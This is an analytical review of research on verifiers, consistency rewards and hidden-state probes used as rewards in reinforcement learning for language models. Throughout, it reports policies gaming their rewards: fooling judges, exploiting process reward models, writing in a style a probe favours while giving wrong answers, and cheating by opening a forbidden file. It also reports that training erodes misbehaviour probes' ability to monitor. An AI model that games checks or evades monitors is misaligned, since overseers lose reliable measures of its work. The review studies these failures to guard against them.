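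If a question has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one at random, the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, from hundreds to roughly a million in this case. The safe method accepts a solution only when every candidate that fits the training data accepts it. This never approves a faulty solution, but it needs many examples before it approves enough of the good ones. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement for every family of verifiers. Some families need far fewer examples. If each candidate permits a different subset of $n$ rules of inference, the number of examples grows with $n$ instead of $2^n$.

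Even the stronger guarantee assumes that the questions keep coming from the same source and that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. Neither guarantee about reasoning steps applies to a verifier trained on outcome labels, like Kato and colleagues', because those labels don't mark where the first error is.

Results with real judges fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to repair a judge by training it on the inputs that had fooled it. During later reinforcement learning, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses seen with the original judge did not recur. But a fresh search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Repeating the measurement is also useful because Zhou and colleagues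 found that verifiers miss more errors from stronger generators, so a policy may become harder to check as it improves, even if it never learns to exploit the verifier.

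## Does rewarding consistency make answers better?

When the reward depends only on matching the answer key, training can improve a model's answers while its reasoning supports them less. To measure how often this happens, *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen vision-language models with GRPO on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. The study saved each model early, midway and late in training, and collected about 719,000 responses. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of the reasoning from each response and compared it with the final answer. A response counted as inconsistent if the two differed or if the reasoning reached no conclusion.

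Inconsistency appeared across models and tasks, and often grew during training. It was more common in mathematics and puzzles than in spatial questions. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, saw the same growth in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Their "reliability-conditioned accuracy" excludes right answers with inconsistent reasoning. Over five benchmarks, training on answers raised ordinary accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but reliability-conditioned accuracy only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the net gain therefore came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support.

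Cao and colleagues also found that when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning, as we would expect if the reward acts only on the answer. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, since reasoning that reaches no conclusion counts as inconsistent and can't be right. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, when they examined Video-R1-7B on MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos. Sound reasoning preceded a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, while flawed reasoning preceded a right answer in 2.5%.

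Rewarding consistency improves accuracy if the model changes its answers to match its reasoning and the reasoning is usually better than the answers. If the model instead changes its reasoning to match its answers, accuracy stays the same.

### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

A model can also settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that agrees with it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measured whether the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning after each token $k$, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. The causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, is

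$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model gives the answer 8 to the pen problem a probability of 0.9 from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

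Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is closer to consistency. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, even if that answer is wrong or differs from the policy's, and 0 otherwise. SR can still catch some misreadings of the question. For example, if the reasoning wrongly prices each pen at 2 pounds, GPT-4o-mini would get 24 without the question but might get 8 with it, which would make SR 0.

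Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The team then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about 5 points higher on average without reasoning than with it. Where either measure had ended high, accuracy was 18 points higher with reasoning. Poor reasoning wasn't limiting accuracy on the first group of tasks, so there was little reason to expect that improving it would make answers better.

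Adding either CIR or SR to the answer reward generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The gain in SR persisted under a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question, so the model hadn't simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

Accuracy did improve when the team first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. But those examples showed the model how to solve the tasks, which a reward for consistency doesn't do.

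### How CORA builds its reward

CORA trains a small verifier for consistency and uses its score alongside the answer reward. CORA treats the consistency check as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The premise is the question plus the reasoning, and the hypothesis is a sentence stating the final answer. Cao and colleagues selected about 90,000 of the responses GPT-5 had labelled and used 80% of them to train ModernBERT-large, a compact model suited to classification.

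On the remaining 20%, the classifier matched GPT-5's labels 87.3% of the time. The match rate was 97.3% on puzzles, 89.2% on spatial questions and 81.0% on mathematics. In mathematics, it accepted 86% of the responses GPT-5 had labeled consistent and 24% of those labeled inconsistent. That gives a J of 0.62 for predicting GPT-5's labels, which does not account for mistakes in those labels.

The classifier's probability that a response is consistent becomes the consistency reward $r_{\text{cons}}$. The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ covers the answer and its format. CORA normalises the two separately within each group of responses and then adds them:

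$$A_i = \alpha\,\hat{A}_i(r_{\text{task}}) + \beta\,\hat{A}_i(r_{\text{cons}})$$

Here $\hat{A}_i(r)$ is the GRPO advantage that response $i$ would get if $r$ were the only reward. For mathematics and puzzles with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5. Suppose the four pen responses get task rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and consistency rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their advantages are then +1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The response whose reasoning leads to 8 has the highest advantage, and the unexplained 8 still has a higher advantage than the consistent 24.

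In other groups, the consistency term can outweigh the task term. If four of eight responses are right and the only consistent response is wrong, that response has a task term of −1 and a consistency term of +1.32, so training makes its wrong answer more likely. When all the answers are wrong and the formats are equally good, the task term is zero and consistency alone determines which responses training reinforces.

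The formula also cancels part of the training schedule. On the spatial and mathematical data, the team gradually lowered a weight that multiplies the consistency reward, but normalisation divides that weight out, apart from the effect of the small constant in GRPO's denominator. As written, the formulas keep the consistency term at full strength until the weight reaches a cutoff, and then the term stops. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, the term would have been active for only about 100 steps, with a $\beta$ of 0.05. This could explain why the model's results on CVBench, the spatial benchmark, hardly changed.

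### What changed under CORA

Cao and colleagues compared CORA with training on answers alone, using four models and five benchmarks. These seven results show how much the outcome varied:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, answer reward only (%) | Accuracy, CORA (%) | Inconsistent, answer reward only (%) | Inconsistent, CORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 13.0 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 8.3 |
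| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 76.1 | 76.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 77.0 | 82.0 | 30.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | AlgoPuzzleVQA | 26.7 | 26.7 | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 59.4 | 61.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 15.4 | 11.7 | 47.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | PuzzleVQA | 51.1 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Over all 20 combinations, inconsistency fell in 17 and accuracy rose in 15, with a median accuracy gain of about half a point. The correlation between the fall in inconsistency and the gain in accuracy is only about 0.2, although Cao and colleagues write that the two go together.

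The largest gain, 12 points on PuzzleVQA for Qwen2-VL-2B, is the hardest to credit to better reasoning, because practically all of the model's responses remained inconsistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little reasoning for a consistency reward to score. That would explain why the responses stayed inconsistent, but not why the answers improved.

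There is also reason to be cautious about the 4-point gain on MathVision. The 7B model started at 13.0%, below the 19.0% of the 3B model from the same series. Jia and colleagues got 26.2% from the same 7B model before any reinforcement learning, on 500 of the benchmark's questions. Cao and colleagues limited mathematical responses to 512 tokens, so many may have stopped before reaching an answer. They also report two different drops in inconsistency on this benchmark, one from 15.8% to 8.3% and another, in a separate breakdown by correctness, from 60.7% to 30.8%. The smaller figures may leave out responses without a readable answer, in which case CORA may have helped partly by getting more responses to finish.

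The breakdown is still useful because it shows which kinds of response became more common:

| Response | MathVision, answer reward only (%) | MathVision, CORA (%) | PuzzleVQA, answer reward only (%) | PuzzleVQA, CORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 9.1 | 15.5 | 62.6 | 73.6 |
| Wrong but consistent | 30.2 | 53.8 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| Right but inconsistent | 1.5 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
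| Wrong and inconsistent | 59.2 | 29.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

On MathVision, the share of consistent responses rose by 30 percentage points, but 24 of those points came from responses with wrong answers. On PuzzleVQA, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose by 11 points, while the share with correct answers rose by only 1. The model mostly kept its correct answers on PuzzleVQA and changed the reasoning before them.

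Consistency also became less predictive of correctness on MathVision, where a perfect consistency judge would have had a J of 0.52 before CORA and 0.29 after it. On PuzzleVQA, J was about zero both before and after.

One of the paper's examples shows how little the reasoning may need to change to match the answer. The question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The model trained only on answers noted that the cone looked smaller, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then correctly answered "traffic cone". After CORA, it again noted that the cone looked smaller, but concluded that the cone's size and position indicated that it was closer. This conclusion matches the answer, but the model had previously taken the same observation about size as evidence that the trailer was closer.

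Two variations on CORA provide better evidence about the effect of consistency itself. In one, the team added the two rewards before normalising them. Inconsistency fell to 1.2% or less on three benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than under CORA on all five, and lower than with the answer reward alone on three. Cao and colleagues explain that late in training, the answers in a group are often all right or all wrong while their consistency scores still vary, so consistency dominates the combined reward. Separate normalisation doesn't prevent this, but the weight $\beta$ limits the effect. The lower weight may therefore matter more than separate normalisation.

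In the other variation, GPT-4o-mini replaced the trained classifier for the spatial questions. The resulting policy was inconsistent in 6.0% of responses, compared with 7.4% for CORA. But as in the first variation, the more consistent policy gave worse answers. Its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 78.2% for CORA and 77.8% for the answer reward alone, and it gave more answers that were consistent but wrong.

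### Making the model answer twice

ACRE, the method by Huang and colleagues, needs no separate judge for its reward. It works on multiple-choice questions. After the model has reasoned and answered, ACRE shuffles the options, supplies the same reasoning again and has the model choose a second time. The reward depends on both choices. If a right first answer is worth 1, and we ignore bonuses for format and length, the totals are:

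| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

When the model's first answer is right, choosing it again after the options are shuffled adds only 0.1 to the reward. The effect is larger for wrong first answers, which earn 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the right option after the shuffle. ACRE therefore works mainly by rewarding reasoning that was good enough to reach the right answer, even though the model first chose a wrong one. This fits the MMVU result, where the common failure was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

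If the reasoning ends with "the answer is C", a model that follows it literally will fail the shuffle test, because it will pick C again even though C is now a different option. Before reinforcement learning, the model kept its original answer on only 5.9% to 31.4% of questions, depending on the benchmark, which Huang and colleagues attribute to reasoning that ends with a letter. Some of the improvement under ACRE may come from reasoning that names the content of an option instead.

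Compared with ordinary GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematical ones. On MathVista, GPT-4o-mini judged 87.5% of ACRE's responses consistent, compared with 81.3% of GRPO's. Training with ACRE took about 24% more computing time.

Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 on the other two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also compared reward values by their accuracy on MMVU, so the gain there comes partly from choosing the best setting. That can't explain all of it, because even the worst setting they report beat GRPO by 2.1 points.

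Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, have the model repeat part of the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method cuts a response off partway, adds slight noise to the image and has the model finish several times. If $N$ new endings produce a set $\mathcal{A}$ of different answers, the added reward is

$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

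where $c$ sets its strength. With four endings, the reward is 0.75$c$ if they all agree and 0.5$c$ if they produce two different answers. The best results came from keeping 80% of the reasoning and sampling four endings. The reward doesn't depend on whether the repeated answer is right. Wang and colleagues assume that flawed reasoning leads to varied answers, which fails when every ending builds on the same misreading.

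The gains from rewarding consistency depend heavily on the training algorithm. The reward raised mean accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.8% to 65.5% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, but only from 63.6% to 64.5% with GRPO. Much of RLOO's 7.7-point gain seems to come from fixing a poor training run, since plain RLOO had done worse than supervised fine-tuning on the same data (58.6%). With the reward, the four algorithms tested reached similar accuracy, between 62.9% and 65.5%.

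Wang and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind 100 right answers on each benchmark. They called reasoning unfaithful if it didn't match published solutions, which measures soundness more than faithfulness. Unfaithful reasoning fell from an average of 25.0 cases per hundred to 21.2. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, but it appeared on all six benchmarks, and ratings by two language models also showed a decrease. On MathVision, 56 of 100 right answers still had unfaithful reasoning.

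### Letting the answer check decide first

A wrong answer can earn credit for consistency under CORA, ACRE and self-consistency sampling. Jia and colleagues avoid this by giving the learned judgment no say over wrong answers. A program first checks each response against the reference answer. The language model gpt-oss-20b then ranks only the right responses to a question, comparing them side by side and allowing ties. If $n$ responses are right, response $i$ gets the score

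$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1}$$

where $b_i$ is the number of right responses ranked below it and $c_i$ the number tied with it. The method subtracts the average score and adds the result to the answer reward. For example, with one response first, two tied for second and one last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and wrong answers get 0. A right answer with poor reasoning still beats every wrong answer.

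| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy (%) | Reliability-conditioned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Answer reward only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Plus a process reward model's step scores | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Plus a separate score for each response | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Plus a ranking of the right responses | 55.9 | 54.7 |

The ranking improved reliability-conditioned accuracy by 7.3 points and ordinary accuracy by 2.3. The gain in ordinary accuracy came entirely from multiple-choice questions, and with 2,500 test questions, some of it could be due to chance. On open-ended questions, accuracy was 44.7% with or without the ranking, while right answers with inconsistent reasoning fell from 3.1% to 0.4%.

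The judge's instructions tell it to penalise calculation mistakes, invalid assumptions and gaps in the logic, as well as inconsistency. This makes the comparison a poor test of consistency alone but a more promising way to get sound reasoning. Part of the ranking's advantage over separate scores may come from steadier rewards. When the team rescored the same responses, the rewards varied less with the ranking, with 38% lower variance. The ranking judge also saw the reference answer, while the judge that scored responses separately did not.

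Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a learned score in the opposite situation, when every sampled answer is wrong. An ordinary answer reward teaches nothing from such a group, and these groups are common. For Qwen2.5-1.5B they made up 45.6% of the questions in the MATH training data, and still 39.9% after one pass of training. VeriGate turns to a process reward model for these questions. If the model gives step $k$ of response $i$ the score $r_{i,k}$, the credit for step $j$ is the sum of the scores from that step to the last step, $S_i$:

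$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 become credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.7. VeriGate then normalises the credits over all the steps in the group, so steps can have different advantages. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.

When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer reward with the product of the step scores, without the gate, the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. With the gate, which restricts the product to groups with no right answer, accuracy was 71.0%. A different process reward model gave the ungated policy's responses a very low average score, which suggests that the policy had learned the quirks of the reward model it was trained against. The ungated reward did little harm to the 7B model, whose accuracy on GSM8K was 92.0%, compared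 with 92.3%.

The complete method added smaller gains, raising average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5B model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7B model. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, and a few low-scoring benchmarks dominate those averages. Adding up the scores of later steps may also favour longer solutions, because they have more scores to add.

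The process reward model in VeriGate scores the quality of steps, not consistency, but the same gate would suit a consistency score. Rewarding consistency among right answers favours reasoning that leads to them, but a consistency score offers little guidance when every answer is wrong.

### Rewards with no reference answers

None of these gates work without an answer key. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, propose a reward called CoVo that uses only the policy's own samples. The policy answers a question several times, and CoVo collects the different final answers. It then goes back through each response and, after each step, measures how likely the policy is to give each of those answers. The distance from the partial response $s_i$ to an answer $y$ is

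$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the next token and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A small distance means the answer is already likely.

CoVo computes two numbers for each response. Consistency is the share of partial states at which the response's own final answer is the nearest one. Volatility is the position of the last state at which another answer is nearer, divided by the number of states. Suppose a response has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and another answer is nearer only at states 0 and 2. Its consistency is 3/5 and its volatility is 2/5. On MATH and MMLU, Zhang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to approach their own answers earlier and fluctuate less than wrong ones.

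All $G$ responses with the same answer share one reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big) \right\|$$

The formula represents each response as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle. Zhang and colleagues intend the reward to fall as volatility rises. But an arrow's length doesn't depend on its angle, so volatility lowers the reward only when several responses give the same answer and differ in volatility. Two such responses with a consistency of 0.6 and volatilities of 0 and 1 would get a reward of 0.53 instead of 0.6. Most of the signal must therefore come from consistency. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the samples varied.

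The results are good for a method that uses no labels. Llama3.2-3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 47.0% before training and 51.8% for GRPO with reference answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2%, higher than both GRPO with reference answers and the 65.4% it scored with worked examples in the prompt. The Llama result is more convincing because even random rewards have produced large gains on this benchmark with some Qwen models.

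CoVo's criterion for good reasoning conflicts with that of Yu and colleagues. A response whose own answer is highly likely from the start gets full consistency from CoVo but a CIR near zero. Under CoVo, a policy that misreads the price of the pens in its first line and goes straight to 24 would score well, and could outscore one that works towards 8 and assigns it a high probability only at the end.

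The simplest reward without reference answers is a majority vote, which treats the most common answer as right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could exploit this by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, so that it always agrees with itself. Voting can still work for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose 20 responses to a hard question are all wrong, and two agree while the other 18 all differ. The vote wrongly rewards two responses and correctly rejects 18, so 90% of its rewards are right. But the only responses it reinforces are wrong, so reward accuracy makes the vote look better than it is.

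On small sets of questions, rewarding consistency raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Longer training on larger sets has had poor results. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, the accuracy of the majority-vote rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The same study tested several rewards derived from the policy's own outputs, and all eventually collapsed, even the most stable by around 1,000 steps. In another experiment, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose.

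As with filtering by votes, a mistake that every sample shares goes uncorrected. CoVo has a similar limit because it learns by comparing different answers to the same question. The bonus for unpredictable steps may delay the loss of variety, but it gives the policy no information about which answer is right.

Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which accuracy stayed level or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

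A limited outside check seems to prevent most of this. One method rewards the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the rewards were based on reference answers. Even a weak check can help if it is used to weight the votes. One tool-based verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted, but weighting votes with it improved on majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using it to filter votes did harm. In another experiment, reference answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

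## What happens when a reading of the model's own hidden states becomes the reward?

A probe on the policy's hidden states may score the same response differently as training proceeds, because each update changes the weights that produce those states. The score of a wrong answer can therefore rise even if the policy still writes the same text. A verifier that reads only text gives the same response the same score unless someone retrains it.

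Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two routes to a higher score. If $s_\theta(y)$ is the probe's score for response $y$, the update that raises the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

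where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability it gives to the response. The left-hand part of the sum makes high-scoring responses more likely, as any reward does. The right-hand part alters the hidden states so that the same response scores higher. In the pen problem, it could raise the score of the 24-pound answer without changing a word of it.

A developer can treat the score as a fixed number when computing the update, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards. The hidden states still change as the policy learns, but the update no longer pushes them directly towards a higher score. A stricter option is to run the policy's responses through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's hidden states. A given text then always gets the same score, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. That text may be no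 more correct, since the policy can learn to write incorrect answers that the probe scores highly, just as it can with a text-based verifier.

A probe with fixed weights can stop working if the model it reads changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model's representations shifted until such a probe no longer caught what it was meant to detect. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its rewards from probes on a judge model and freezes both the probes and the judge.

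### What damages the probe

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared these options using probes that detect misbehaviour, not wrong answers. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. The researchers subtracted the probe's score for cheating from the reward for solving the puzzle. Ordinary GRPO raised cheating from about 15% of responses to 100%, while every version of the penalty nearly eliminated it. But when gradients flowed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy on held-out responses fell from 98% to 57%, compared with 87% to 90% for the other versions. A newly fitted probe still reached 97% or 98%, so the hidden states still contained the information in a different form.

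That test is a poor test of freezing because its frozen version used a different, larger model. A test on harmful requests, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, is more informative. With gradients flowing through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe only supplied a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The team also took a run that scored responses with a frozen copy and changed it only by adding the gradient through a probe on the policy. This lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Each setting had only one run, but this is good evidence that the gradient causes the drop in AUROC.

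Freezing the model that supplies the hidden states made much less difference. The team also computed rewards without that gradient, using a simpler reading of the hidden states: the direction between their averages for harmful and safe answers. The original probe's AUROC ended at 0.84 for Mistral and 0.85 for Llama, whether the hidden states came from the changing policy or from a frozen copy. In longer runs with the frozen copy, answers still turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

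Probes can also lose accuracy when they play no part in the reward. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during GRPO training on code, and one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. But in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a probe for whether a problem's answer was derivable kept an AUROC of about 0.90 or more after reinforcement learning, although its scores for underivable problems rose so far that its original cutoff would have misclassified many of them. A uniform shift in scores would not disrupt GRPO, but it would cause errors in a filter with a fixed threshold.

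### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. This work also comes from Goodfire. The training questions ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked the claims in the model's answers and graded its attempts to fix the false ones. Four probes learned to predict Gemini's labels:

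- The localization probe finds the factual claims in an answer.
- The classification probe estimates whether a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction replaces the error with a true statement.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a withdrawal identifies the specific error.

When the classification probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the system asks the policy to keep, correct or withdraw it. In one answer, the trained policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked a Siemens bid for Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then withdrew the claim, writing that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition that year. Gemini counted this as a good withdrawal because the Commission had blocked the deal in 2019.

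During training, all four probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The frozen copy also judges the form of each attempt by writing out verdicts. The reward for an attempt to correct or withdraw a claim follows these rules:

1. An illegible, badly formatted or overlong attempt gets −0.2.
2. An attempt that is vague, mentions the correction set-up, or doesn't do what it set out to do gets 0.
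3. Any other correction gets the correction probe's probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If it fails a stricter test of how specific it is, the limit is 0.65.
4. Any other withdrawal gets the retraction probe's probability minus an adjustable penalty, limited to the same range and multiplied by 0.65.

The penalty rises when the policy withdraws more than 40% of the claims it acts on, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it. If the relevant probe gives a probability of 0.8 and the penalty is 0.1, the reward is 0.8 for a specific correction and about 0.46 for a withdrawal. None of these rules involves checking the correction against an outside source.

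The headline result is 58% fewer false claims, counting withdrawn claims as removed. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and training cut that by 10%, to 15.8. When the system inserted corrections as the model wrote, the number fell to about 9.6, apparently because earlier corrections made the model more careful. Successful corrections and withdrawals, minus the damage done to true claims, removed another 2.2, leaving about 7.4.

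Reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of that reduction. By the paper's formula, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and inserted corrections. The trained model made about 57% fewer with one attempt per claim, and 58% fewer when using the probes to select from 32 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded attempts gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

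Training also made the model more likely to drop true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, which the headline result does not show. The original model kept 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model kept almost none. The published rules give no positive reward for keeping a flagged claim, so training did little to encourage it. The problem affected about one true claim per answer.

### Did the policy exploit the probes?

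The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 for the original model. These counts matter because a policy could reduce its false claims by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 999 comparisons. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to choose among 32 attempts, with hidden states from either the original model or the trained policy as input. The success rates were almost identical, so the probes still worked on the policy after 360 training steps. Fel and colleagues likewise found that probes mostly keep working if no gradient passes through them.

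Gemini graded the final outputs and had also labelled the probes' training data, so a policy that had learned to make errors Gemini misses would pass this evaluation. The researchers did check more than 500 labels and grades by hand. They read rewards from a frozen copy of the model to prevent evasion and consider this effective, but they report no run that reads rewards from the changing policy. Without that comparison, the results don't establish that freezing the copy is why the system worked.

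The choice of probes over written judgments is better supported. In an earlier version of the project, the reward came from Gemma's written grades of its own corrections, and the policy made more false claims. Computing the rewards with probes also cost only about $3,800 over 300 steps, while the team estimated that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,000.

### A student project in which accuracy collapsed

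Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got the opposite result with a probe for correctness in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student report for a Stanford course. Its reward experiments use one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The task is Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. A short program checks the answers.

Their probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the token that ends the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.98 on 406 held-out puzzles, and using it to choose among 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then made the probe's score the entire reward and trained with RLOO for 100 steps. The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from the answer checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The checker's score stayed fairly steady for about the first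 30 steps, so a short trial might have missed the problem. In a second run, from a checkpoint with no previous reinforcement learning, the checker's score fell almost immediately.

The policy had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. In the second run, every response contained at least three of seven stock features, such as the phrase "step by step" or numbered steps, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained with the answer checker. When the target was 25, one response gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

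The report describes the model that supplied the hidden states as frozen, but the code reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round, so it changed along with the policy. No gradient passed through the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had given the probe's direction a causal role, by adding it to the hidden states and comparing the effect with that of a random direction. After training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with the random one at one strength, and 5 points lower at another. With about 97 test cases, these differences could be due to chance. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but that training had not targeted, had almost no effect.

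Two training setups limited the probe's influence. The first multiplied its score by the answer checker's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The policy didn't collapse, and its accuracy on first answers was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when trained with the answer checker alone. The second used the probe to select four of every eight responses for training and the checker to reward them, and accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain is statistically significant in the report's more conservative analysis.

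The effect of the 0.1 limit may also depend on the training algorithm. Suppose four responses to a puzzle are all wrong, and the probe gives one of them 0.9 and the others 0.1. Their rewards are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. RLOO gives the first response an advantage of only 0.08, but GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would give it 1.73. So I would not assume that the multiplied reward is safe under GRPO.

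A third proposal uses the probe as a baseline, the amount an algorithm subtracts from each reward. Instead of RLOO's usual average reward of the other $G-1$ responses, the students would subtract the average of the probe's values $v_j$ for those responses:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

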